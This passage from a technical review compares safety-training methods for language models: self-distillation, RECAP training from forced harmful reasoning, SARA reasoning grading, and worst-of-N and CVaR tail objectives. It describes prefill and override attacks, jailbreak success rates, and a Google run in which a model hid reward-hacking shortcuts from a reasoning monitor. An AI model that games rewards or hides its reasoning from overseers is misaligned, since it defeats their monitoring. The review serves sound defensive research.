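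Their own test of the loss suggests caution. On Qwen3-0.6B they kept everything else fixed and changed only the direction of the KL divergence:

| Loss on fresh samples | Harmful | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher to student | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Student to teacher | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Average of both (OPSA) | 15.4% | 6.4% |

The choice of direction moved harm by 3.6 points, as much as the whole gap between ThinkSafe and OPSA on that model.

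The density of the feedback seems to matter less than where it falls. GRPO and standard self-distillation both use fresh samples. In Liu and colleagues' table, the two Qwen models complied with almost the same share of harmful requests after either method, while GRPO was clearly better on the DeepSeek model. GRPO led to more over-refusal on all three models, so self-distillation's feedback on each token may help a model refuse only when it should. But EOPSA discards about 99% of that feedback and does better. When Liu and colleagues trained only on words that mark a shift from carrying out a task to checking its safety, they cut harm from 45.6% to 10.7% with fewer than one token per two answers.

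Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, come closest to isolating the effect of which model generates the samples. Their teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers filtered and rewrote its original training text for safety, and the student is its ordinary counterpart, SmolLM2-1.7B. In both conditions, the student learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position, but the student generates the text in the on-policy condition and the teacher generates it in the off-policy condition.

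Average attack success was almost the same at first, 0.16% on-policy and 0.31% off-policy. After both students trained for one pass on harmless mathematics problems, it rose to 5.2% for the on-policy student and 15.5% for the off-policy student. Ordinary safety training without a teacher ended at 14.2%, so the off-policy student gained no lasting protection over ordinary training. The on-policy student also scored slightly higher on general capability, at 48.2% against 46.5%.

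On-policy training also lowered the probability of harmful words much more than off-policy training did on text that the original student tended to write. This fits the argument for fresh samples, because a safe teacher rarely writes the openings that an unsafe student needs to learn from. However, the two conditions used opposite directions of KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy sampling. The ten-point gap is larger than the effect of direction in Fu and colleagues' test, but the models and tests differ.

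A cleaner experiment would apply OPSA's loss to answers sampled from the student once, before training, in one run and to answers sampled during training in another. None of these studies reports that comparison.

### Forced openings and repeated attempts

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), models trained with offline DPO refused less often after forced openings than models trained on safe answers with the supervised loss. Adding harmful openings to the training data helped considerably. Without them, models tended to become more vulnerable as the forced opening grew longer.

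Fu and colleagues ran the most relevant on-policy test, using 159 HarmBench requests. Each cell lists the average success rate of forced openings, then the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Before | ThinkSafe, fixed answers | OPSA, on-policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% / 72.3% | 5.7% / 11.3% | 2.3% / 3.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% / 55.3% | 3.8% / 6.9% | 0% / 0% |
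| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% / 21.4% | 0.2% / 0.6% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% / 76.1% | 14.3% / 26.4% | 3.6% / 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% / 37.7% | 8.2% / 15.1% | 0.4% / 1.3% |

OPSA did better on every model, although neither method trains on deliberately forced openings. Before training, these models often complied with harmful requests without a forced opening, so their own samples contained many harmful openings to learn from. A model that already refuses 99.9% of the time would produce far fewer. Training on the fixed answers also gave most of the protection, cutting average attack success on Qwen3-8B from 13.0% to 0.2%.

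Against the PAIR attack, OPSA had a higher average success rate than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. OPSA's main harm tests used greedy decoding, so they can't show whether it made rare harmful samples rarer. The nearest evidence comes from a set of human-written jailbreak prompts. On Qwen3-8B after OPSA, these succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one of them worked for 61.6% of the requests.

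## What does reinforcement learning from harmful openings add?

On-policy training can't correct a harmful answer that the model never samples, but a developer can supply the start of one and reward the model for ending safely. Recovery examples also supply a harmful opening, but they train the model to copy a written refusal. With reinforcement learning, the model has to work out how to recover by itself. The main experiments use reasoning models and supply the start of the reasoning rather than the start of the answer.

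### How a flawed start carries into the answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought c before its answer a. For a request x, the probability of the whole output is

π(c, a | x) = π(c | x) · π(a | x, c)

Every token of the answer therefore depends on the reasoning before it, so someone who forces the first part of c can change the answer without editing it directly.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026; first released in October 2025) measured how strong this effect is in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about each of the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject and made other models continue from there. The table gives the percentage of final answers that GPT-4o judged safe. The first five models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to reason.

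| Model | No forced start | Start written by Qwen-1.5B | Start written by Qwen-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

Reasoning openings from the least safe model lowered the scores of the four larger DeepSeek models by 21 points on average. Openings from Qwen-32B made most of the weaker models safer but made Qwen3-4B less safe, because Qwen-32B's reasoning was worse than Qwen3-4B's own. The models seem to follow whatever reasoning they are given, good or bad.

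The same thing happened outside safety. On the MATH500 problems, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it continued from Qwen-1.5B's reasoning, and Qwen-1.5B's rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued from Qwen-32B's. The rise is weaker evidence, since 200 words from a strong model may already contain much of the solution.

### The RECAP method

During training, Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, makes the model start from flawed reasoning that always points away from the answer the developer wants. For a harmful request, this reasoning begins with a plan to help, and for a harmless request, it leans towards refusing.

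Peng and colleagues make the harmful starts by sampling five chains of thought per request from DeepSeek's Qwen-7B at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.95. They use a safety classifier to select a chain it labels unsafe or, if there is none, the one it rates least likely to be safe. The over-cautious starts come from a copy of the same model that they fine-tuned until it refused too much. They generate all the chains once, before reinforcement learning begins, and keep the first 500 words of each.

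The model being trained then writes 16 continuations of each start, each with the rest of the reasoning and a final answer. The reward depends only on the request and the final answer. In simplified form, training maximises the average over prompts of

(1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) · Aᵢ ), summing only over positions t > ℓ

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of continuation i, calculated as in GRPO, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t in that continuation divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.28. The forced prefix is ℓ tokens long, with ℓ = 0 for ordinary prompts, and n is the total number of tokens after the prefix across all 16 continuations. This is the loss of DAPO, the GRPO variant from the previous section, except that it leaves out the prefix tokens.

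As in recovery training, excluding the prefix from the loss avoids rewarding the harmful words. That risk is smaller here because all 16 continuations share the prefix and their advantages sum to zero, so the prefix's gradients would largely cancel. Excluding it also keeps hundreds of tokens from counting toward n, which would dilute the signal from the text the model wrote.

A forced start also produces harmful samples, which are otherwise rare in on-policy training. After plain DAPO training, Llama-8B answered 3.2% of StrongReject requests unsafely, but 20.8% after a forced harmful start. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of answers gives a training signal only if it contains both safe and unsafe ones. If every request carried equal risk, 40% of groups of 16 would be mixed without the forced start and 98% with it. RECAP's main runs used a continuous safety score, so groups of only safe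 answers still gave some signal, but those groups contained no failed recoveries to learn from.

The training set had 5,000 prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Source | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | BeaverTails | Safety score from Granite-Guardian-3.1-8B |
| Harmless requests that models tend to refuse | 1,000 | STAR-1 | Helpfulness score from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Mathematics | 3,000 | GSM8K and MATH | Correct final answer |

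Half of the harmful and harmless requests, about 1,000 prompts in all, had a forced start, but none of the mathematics problems did. Training made a single pass through the data.

### Gains over ordinary reinforcement learning

The comparison model was trained with DAPO on the same prompts without forced starts. Each cell below gives the score before training, after plain DAPO and after RECAP. The first four rows show the percentage of safe answers, and the last two the percentage of helpful answers to harmless requests.

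| Test | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, StrongReject | 57.8 / 96.8 / 99.7 | 68.7 / 99.0 / 99.0 |
| The same with forced reasoning | 45.1 / 79.2 / 98.7 | 49.2 / 80.5 / 98.1 |
| Disguised requests, WildJailbreak | 24.4 / 72.9 / 88.8 | 34.4 / 77.6 / 91.7 |
| Disguised requests, Fortress | 60.8 / 68.9 / 86.8 | 57.9 / 67.9 / 80.2 |
| Harmless requests, XSTest | 90.4 / 78.0 / 91.9 | 96.0 / 96.8 / 96.8 |
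| Harmless requests, Fortress | 90.0 / 82.8 / 91.8 | 95.0 / 95.0 / 97.6 |

Peng and colleagues report gains over DAPO of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on disguised ones and 7.8% in helpfulness. These are relative increases, equal to about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points.

The 12.3% comes almost entirely from the forced-reasoning test, which resembles the training. On ordinary StrongReject requests, DAPO alone had already brought both models to at least 96.8%, so there was little left to gain. The improvement on disguised requests matters more, because those tests forced no reasoning. However, DAPO alone was a weak baseline on Fortress, where it scored 68% to 69%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data scored about 74% on both models.

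The helpfulness gain is the least certain of the three because plain DAPO scored only 78.0% on XSTest with Llama-8B in this experiment, but about 90% in runs without the mathematics problems.

RECAP also worked with GRPO in place of DAPO, with a pass-or-fail safety reward, and on Qwen3-4B with forced starts written by a small Llama model. It improved resistance to attacks that didn't appear in training. When requests were disguised as code, Llama-8B gave safe answers 79% to 85% of the time after RECAP, compared with 52% to 63% after DAPO. Roughly one answer in five was still harmful against the strongest version of the disguise. Human raters who checked 250 answers found 92.8% of RECAP's safe and 82.0% of DAPO's, within a percentage point of GPT-4o's figures.

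### How many prefixes, and how long?

Peng and colleagues varied the share and length of the forced starts on Llama-8B. They used only the 2,000 safety prompts and forced reasoning only on harmful requests.

| Setting | Forced reasoning | WildJailbreak | Fortress | Helpful, XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forced starts | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 |
| 25% of harmful prompts | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 |
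| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| 100 words | 93.0 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| 300 words | 96.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| 500 words | 98.4 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 91.2 |
| 700 words | 97.1 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

Forcing the start on a quarter of the harmful prompts gave most of the protection against forced reasoning, but the gains on disguised requests appeared only at half or more. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop at 100% to the model getting no practice in starting safe reasoning by itself. They chose 50% and 500 words as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness. The rows for 50% and for 500 words appear to describe the same setting but differ by 4.5 points on WildJailbreak, so smaller differences in the table may be noise.

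The content of the forced start mattered far more than its length. When Peng and colleagues trained the model on harmful requests with safe reasoning as the forced start, it gave safe answers to only 71.9% of ordinary StrongReject requests, against 97.4% with no forced starts and 98.1% with unsafe ones. On WildJailbreak, it scored 33.9% with safe starts, 63.4% with none and 89.5% with unsafe ones. After a safe start, the model can earn the reward by continuing, so it doesn't learn to begin safe reasoning or to leave unsafe reasoning.

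### Overriding the model again

A model might recover once but give in when someone overrides its recovery. To test this, Peng and colleagues let the model finish, told it to disregard the discussion so far, and forced the same flawed reasoning again. The share of safe answers after one, two and three rounds was 79.2%, 70.3% and 69.7% for DAPO, and 98.7%, 98.1% and 97.4% for RECAP. Three rounds aren't many, but most of DAPO's decline came in the second, and RECAP fell only 1.3 points in total.

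Another test replaced the entire chain of thought with flawed reasoning, so that the model had to answer immediately. RECAP's answers were safe 98.1% of the time on Llama-8B and 96.5% on Qwen-14B, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% for DAPO. (Both Llama figures are identical to those from the second override round, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

In the replacement test, the model had no chance to correct its reasoning, and it still refused. RECAP's success therefore can't come entirely from the model correcting its reasoning and then following the corrected version. The model must have learned, at least in part, to answer safely whatever its reasoning contains.

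When the model can continue its reasoning after a forced start, it often corrects that reasoning, but not right away. The first self-reflection came after the first quarter of the text the model generated in 69% of cases, and in the last quarter in 12%. This is evidence against the idea that a model trained with RECAP merely detects where the forced text ends. It also means that the model may write much harmful reasoning before it corrects itself, which a reward based only on the final answer does not take into account.

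### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and answer differ in safety. They count a chain of thought as safe if at least one sentence identifies the harmful intent and gives it as a reason to refuse or redirect, or if a classifier finds no harm in the text as a whole. The mismatch rate is the share of outputs in which the reasoning and the answer get different labels.

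On StrongReject, a forced harmful start raised the mismatch rate, the share of outputs where only one of the reasoning and the answer was safe, from 5.8% to 37.4% for Gemma4-8B and from 2.6% to 33.2% for the DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B. For GPT-oss-20B, it rose only from 0% to 1.6%. Gemma's answers stayed safe 97.4% of the time, so nearly all of its mismatches were unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. The reverse can be more dangerous because the answer itself is harmful, but it seems to be rarer. In a sample of 100 outputs from another model, the automatic judges found 13 cases of unsafe reasoning with a safe answer and five of the reverse.

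Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch deceptive, but the measurement doesn't support a claim that strong. A model that plans to help, reconsiders and refuses has changed its decision, and the metric doesn't show that it intended to mislead. The harm is more concrete when users can read the reasoning, because a final refusal doesn't remove instructions they have already seen.

Their explanation is that rewards for final answers leave the reasoning stage unsupervised. As evidence, they found that models' internal states for harmful and harmless requests were much further apart just before the answer than just before the reasoning. But GPT-oss-20B showed the same pattern despite having almost no mismatch, so the pattern alone can't be the cause.

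### Grading the reasoning as well

SARA, the method that Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps RECAP's forced starts and changes the reward. For a harmful request it is

R = ½ · C · S + ½ · A

C and A are a classifier's scores for the safety of the chain of thought and of the answer, both between 0 and 1. S rewards early recognition of harm:

S = 1 − k/N

where N is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k the number that come before the first one to recognise the harm. If no sentence does, S is 0.

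Suppose the answer is perfectly safe, and the reasoning has 20 sentences with a safety score of 0.9. If the fifth sentence recognises the harm, S is 0.8 and the total reward is 0.86. If no sentence recognises it, the total reward is 0.5. RECAP would give both outputs the same reward.

The formula has no term that compares the reasoning with the answer, so it penalises a mismatch only indirectly, by withholding the reward for whichever of the two is unsafe. A model can also raise S without recognising the harm any earlier, by writing more sentences after the one that recognises it.

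Zhou and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with and without forced starts on half of the requests. Each cell gives the percentage of chains of thought in which the model recognises the harm, the percentage of safe answers and the mismatch rate.

| Model | Reward | Forced starts in training | Test with forced reasoning, StrongReject | Ordinary test, SafeChain |
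| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer only | No | 51.8 / 99.8 / 35.5 | 75.2 / 99.2 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer only (RECAP) | Yes | 57.8 / 99.4 / 29.1 | 71.0 / 98.8 / 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | SARA | No | 62.9 / 92.1 / 22.0 | 89.0 / 97.8 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | SARA | Yes | 75.1 / 97.4 / 14.7 | 72.8 / 95.4 / 3.6 |
| Qwen2-14B | Answer only | No | 53.7 / 92.7 / 34.5 | 81.6 / 96.6 / 5.4 |
| Qwen2-14B | Answer only (RECAP) | Yes | 70.9 / 99.0 / 19.5 | 75.8 / 96.6 / 4.2 |
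| Qwen2-14B | SARA | No | 76.4 / 90.2 / 18.8 | 90.2 / 95.2 / 4.6 |
| Qwen2-14B | SARA | Yes | 77.0 / 95.9 / 15.3 | 80.4 / 95.0 / 5.4 |

With forced starts in training, SARA's mismatch rate was about half of RECAP's on the smaller model and about a fifth lower on the larger one. But unsafe answers after forced reasoning rose from 0.6% to 2.6% on the smaller model and from 1.0% to 4.2% on the larger one. A developer who hides the reasoning from users might reasonably prefer RECAP.

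A simpler reward did nearly as well on Qwen3-8B. When Zhou and colleagues graded only the overall safety of the reasoning, not the answer, 99.4% of answers after forced reasoning were safe and the mismatch rate was 15.6%. The full formula mainly increased the share of reasoning that explicitly recognises the harm, from 64.2% to 75.1%. The same model judged recognition during training and in the main test, but two other judges found gaps of similar size between SARA and RECAP after forced reasoning.

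The table's results for forced starts are less favourable than Peng and colleagues'. On the smaller model, forced starts did not improve answer safety under RECAP, even after forced reasoning. On the ordinary test, they lowered recognition of harm in all four comparisons and did not raise answer safety in any of them.

Differences between the two sets of experiments could explain this. Zhou and colleagues used openings of little more than 100 tokens instead of 500 words, used four continuations per prompt instead of 16, and trained for only about 63 batches. Peng and colleagues found that plain DAPO led on ordinary prompts early in training and RECAP overtook it later, so a short run may stop before the benefit appears. Their gains on ordinary prompts were also measured on disguised requests, which are harder than those in SafeChain.

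### When training cleans up the reasoning

Grading the reasoning may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well without changing what it does, and SARA's own metrics can't detect this.

Google estimated the size of this effect from a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked at reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn the reward without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

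If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Undisclosed shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. On that reading, the model hid more of its shortcuts without taking fewer. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in disclosure. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

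An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring* (2025), found that adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward made coding agents more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimisation was light. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning can become obfuscated under optimisation pressure. Their runs were short, so they may have avoided this, but they didn't check.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), adding a KL penalty led models to take shortcuts while their reasoning described solving the task properly, possibly because the penalty kept the reasoning close to the original model's honest style while the reward changed the solution. RECAP's objective has no KL term, and Zhou and colleagues switched theirs off.

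Google's result only partly applies to refusals, because a classifier can read a harmful answer whatever the reasoning says, and SARA grades the answer too. Shortcuts in code are harder to spot from the solution alone, so developers rely more on the reasoning to find them. The risk is that a model trained with SARA on harmful requests could also write safe-looking reasoning when it takes such shortcuts. A developer could test for this by giving models trained with RECAP and with SARA the same coding tasks with known shortcuts, and counting how many each model takes without mentioning them.

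## Can training target the worst of many samples?

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward of single answers. That average is the same for a model with a 1% chance of harm on every request and one that always answers 1% of requests harmfully and the rest safely. After 100 independent samples per request, the first model has given at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests and the second to 1%.

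If p is the chance that one sampled response to a request is harmful, a worst-of-N objective minimises 1 − (1−p)^N, whose slope is N(1−p)^(N−1). With N = 100 and p = 1%, the slope is 37, so a small cut in p lowers this objective 37 times as much as it lowers average harm. At p = 10% the slope is only 0.003, and at p = 100% it is zero. Training only for the worst of 100 would therefore give a developer almost no signal on the requests that fail most often, so the objective would also need to include average harm.

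Some methods replace the average with a limit on how many requests fail. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a low average can coexist with severe failures on a fixed share of examples. Their fine-tuning method limits the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a set threshold. In their main experiments, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on up to 5% of examples. This limit addresses failures concentrated in a few requests, but not repeated sampling. If a safe answer's probability falls from 100% to 99%, its loss rises by only 0.01, so the first model in the example would pass on every request.

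### From a decoding procedure to a reward

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, build the decoding procedure into the training objective. They treat it as a map T that turns the model's distribution over answers, π, into the distribution T(π) that comes out at the end. Ordinary sampling leaves π unchanged. Worst-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one with the lowest reward, which gives

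WoN(y|x) = N · π(y|x) · (1 − C(x, y))^(N−1)

Here C(x, y) is the share of the model's answers to request x that score below y. The last factor is the chance that the other N − 1 draws all score higher. With N = 4, the lowest-scoring answers become four times as likely as under ordinary sampling, and a median answer half as likely.

The next step is to apply the same map to the model being trained and to its starting model q. The win rate W is the share of comparisons in which the new model's output gets the higher reward. For worst-of-4, this compares the worst of four answers from one model with the worst of four from the other. Training maximises

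W(T(π), T(q)) − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The KL penalty applies to the models before the map, because the model must also stay useful to people who sample it in other ways.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning with a transformed reward R has the same best solution as the new objective. Their proof uses the known solution for ordinary reinforcement learning, π*(y|x) ∝ q(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β), which is also used to derive DPO. If π* is the best model for the new objective, setting R = β · log(π*/q) makes it the best model for ordinary training too.

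That proves the reward exists, but computing it this way requires already knowing the best solution. A second theorem shows that R(x, y) must equal the rate at which the win rate rises as answer y becomes more likely, measured at the best solution. In principle, a developer could alternate between updating R and updating the model. For a language model, this would require summing over every possible answer, and Balashankar and colleagues have no proof that the procedure would reach the best solution.

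### Calibration and the worst-of-N transformation

Their practical method, InfAlign-CTRL, avoids the alternation in three steps:

1. For each training prompt, sample K = 100 answers from the starting model. The calibrated reward u of a new answer is the share of those 100 that it beats, with ties counting half.
2. Apply a function Φ to u, chosen to suit the decoding procedure.
3. Run ordinary KL-penalised reinforcement learning on Φ(u), using PPO.

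If no two answers get the same reward and each answer is improbable, the starting model's calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The best Φ then doesn't depend on the reward model or the language model, so a developer can find it on a toy distribution without training anything.

For worst-of-N, the theory gives a penalty proportional to (1 − u)^(2N−1) at the point where the new model still equals the starting one. With N = 4 the exponent is 7, and a median answer gets 1/128 of the penalty of the lowest-ranked answer. Balashankar and colleagues use a simpler function that does almost as well for N = 4:

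Φ(u) = −e^(−10u)

The reward is −1 for the lowest-ranked answer, −0.37 at the tenth percentile and −0.007 at the median. Moving an answer from the bottom to the tenth percentile raises its reward by 0.63, whereas moving it from the median to the top raises it by less than 0.01. The training signal therefore comes almost entirely from bad answers and hardly distinguishes good answers from excellent ones.

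To see how much this can matter, suppose the harmful answers to a request are exactly the lowest-ranked 1%, the ranking is perfect, and training finds the best solution. The table compares two rewards, both at a KL divergence of 0.12 from the starting model.

| Reward | Win rate, single answers | Harm per answer | At least one harmful in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 50% | 1% | 63% |
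| Calibrated reward u | 64% | 0.37% | 31% |
| Worst-of-N reward Φ(u) | 60% | 0.011% | 1.1% |

The transformation lowers the ordinary win rate by four points but makes harm more than 30 times rarer than the untransformed reward does. Real training falls well short of these assumptions, especially the assumption of perfect ranking.

### The harmlessness experiment

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which each conversation has two candidate replies and a human preference between them. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 S on the preferred replies to serve as the language model, and also trained a reward model from PaLM-2 S on about 42,000 examples. They compared the method with PPO using the uncalibrated reward, IPO (a relative of DPO), and BonBon and BOND, which both train a model to imitate best-of-N sampling. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the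 answers.

At N = 4, InfAlign-CTRL's worst-of-N win rate was up to 5% higher than the best baseline's. The transformation −e^(−10u) worked best, as the toy calculation had predicted. The method also improved on the baselines at N = 32. On the two other tasks, best-of-4 win rate improved by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summarisation.

These gains are modest. The judge agreed with human preferences on harmlessness only 77.0% of the time, about as often as human raters agree with each other on such data, so a difference of a few per cent is hard to interpret.

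A win rate also doesn't measure how often the model causes harm. If the worst of four answers is always dangerous for both models, but slightly less so for the new model than for the starting one, the new model wins every comparison while still giving at least one dangerous answer to every request. A model can also win by refusing more politely than one that was already safe.

Calibration causes the same problem in training because ranks don't measure severity. If the starting model always refuses one prompt and answers another harmfully half the time, the calibrated rewards for both prompts have the same even spread. Training then penalises the clumsiest refusals to the first prompt as heavily as the most harmful answers to the second.

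### Measuring the tail in absolute terms

*InfAlign* would be easier to assess if it reported attack success rates at several values of N. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports such figures for an attack that keeps trying random variations of each request. Within 7,200 attempts, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests against the original Llama2-7B and 14% against the same model with the defence tested in that paper. For Gemma2-2B, the rates were 82% and 12%. One comparison defence on Llama2-7B failed on 40.7% of requests after 1,200 attempts and 58.0% after 7,200. If all requests had been equally risky, the second figure would have been about 96%, so the remaining risk was concentrated in some requests, as in the second example model.

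Brute-force sampling becomes expensive when harm is very rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model's internal activations to get an unsafe version, u, which gives harmful answers more often, and draw n answers from it. The estimate for the original model is

P(harm) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ 1(yᵢ is harmful) · π(yᵢ|x) / u(yᵢ|x)

If the unsafe version writes a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each time it appears, it counts as only 1/1,000 of an answer. The estimate works well only if the unsafe version is similar enough to the original to produce the harmful answers the original would give.

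### Optimising the mean of the worst outcomes

A standard measure for this kind of problem in finance is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to language models, using the reward minus the KL penalty as the outcome.

If a harmful answer counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, the CVaR of harm on one request is p/α, up to a maximum of 1. With α = 1%, the first example model scores 1 on every request and the second averages 0.01, so the measure separates them clearly. Like worst-of-N, it has the weakness that once p exceeds α, reducing p slightly doesn't change the score. Graded rewards reduce this problem because the score can still improve when the worst answers become less harmful.

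Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so that an operator can choose the level of caution after training. For a reward Z they use an equivalent form of CVaR that needs no sorting:

CVaR(Z) = max over η of ( η − (1/α) · E( max(η − Z, 0) ) )

The best η is the threshold below which the worst fraction α of rewards fall. A small network learns to predict this threshold for each prompt and each α, while the language model learns to avoid responses with rewards below it.

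The table shows their results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on a data set covering 19 categories of harm. A cost model scored the answers, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| Training | Mean of worst 20% of answers | Mean of worst 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed at worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed at worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on close to the average made the worst samples much worse. The adjustable model did about as well as models trained separately for each level of caution, with roughly 8% more training time. The model fixed at the worst 10% also beat the one fixed at the worst 90% on the near-average measure, so this safety data gave little reason to choose less caution. Caution did lower scores on a film-review task that rewarded positive sentiment, where the mean of the worst 80% was 0.79 for the more cautious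 model and 0.89 for the less cautious one.

Liu and colleagues also did not target any tail smaller than the worst tenth of answers, and a harmful answer with a probability of 0.1% barely affects the mean of that tenth. They acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing α.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model. They sort each model's scores and require the weighted reductions at matching ranks to add up to at least a set amount. Putting the weight on the highest scores gives a version of CVaR. The rule counts reductions but doesn't subtract increases, so a model could satisfy an evenly weighted version and still have a worse tail.

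On Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated the CVaR version's answers safe on 97% of test prompts. The figure was 93% for Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost, and 55% after supervised fine-tuning alone. But the two methods were nearly tied on HarmBench, where a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons, more harmful in 24.9% and equal in the rest. The CVaR version also scored lower on helpfulness.

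Chittepu and colleagues pool the costs of answers to all prompts into one distribution. Both example models then have the same distribution, with 1% harmful answers, so they get the same score whatever weights are chosen. A tail objective protects against someone repeating the same request only if it is calculated separately for each request.

### Paying for rare samples

On-policy training produces few harmful samples, and tail objectives make this problem worse because they discard most of the samples generated. Estimating the mean of the worst 0.1% of answers to a prompt takes about 1,000 sampled answers for each one used in the estimate.

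Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find low-reward answers. Its target distribution is

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(−c · r(x, y))

where r is the reward and c sets how strongly the sampler favours bad answers. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 0.1% and score 10 points below safe ones. With c = 0.7, a perfect sampler would produce harmful answers about half the time. The main model trains on its own samples as usual, and a second loss lowers the probability of the sampler's finds. As the main model improves, the target changes, so the sampler has to keep learning.

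Zhao and colleagues first tried this on a case small enough to compute exactly. DistilGPT2 wrote two tokens after one prompt, and an output counted as bad if it contained any word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly lowered the probability of bad outputs, then levelled off. With the learned sampler, the probability kept falling and ended far lower, at almost the same average reward.

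The larger tests used SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, with answers of up to 20 and 100 tokens respectively. The method needs two sets of samples per step, so it got half as many updates as the baselines to keep the comparison fair. It still had a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of very low-reward answers, but with a weaker KL penalty, baselines with twice as many updates did better. The method may also struggle with a well-trained model, because the sampler needs some bad answers to learn from. It lowers the probability of bad answers by gradient ascent, which has no lower bound and so can damage the model's ordinary language. It also leaves the developer with a second model trained to be harmful.

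### When the reward model is wrong in the tail

Selecting the lowest-scoring of many answers also selects harmless answers that the reward model wrongly scores low. If 0.1% of answers are harmful and the reward model gives low scores to all of them, but also to 1% of the harmless ones, only about 9% of the low-scoring answers are harmful. Harmful answers that the reward model scores well are not selected, however many answers are sampled.

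Calibrating with 100 answers also limits how well the reward can separate harmful answers from merely poor ones. When harm has a probability of 0.1%, about 90% of such sets contain no harmful answer. A harmful answer then outscores none of the 100 and gets a reward of −1, while a clumsy refusal that outscores just one gets −0.90. The two are nearly equal in training, although the difference between them matters most for safety.

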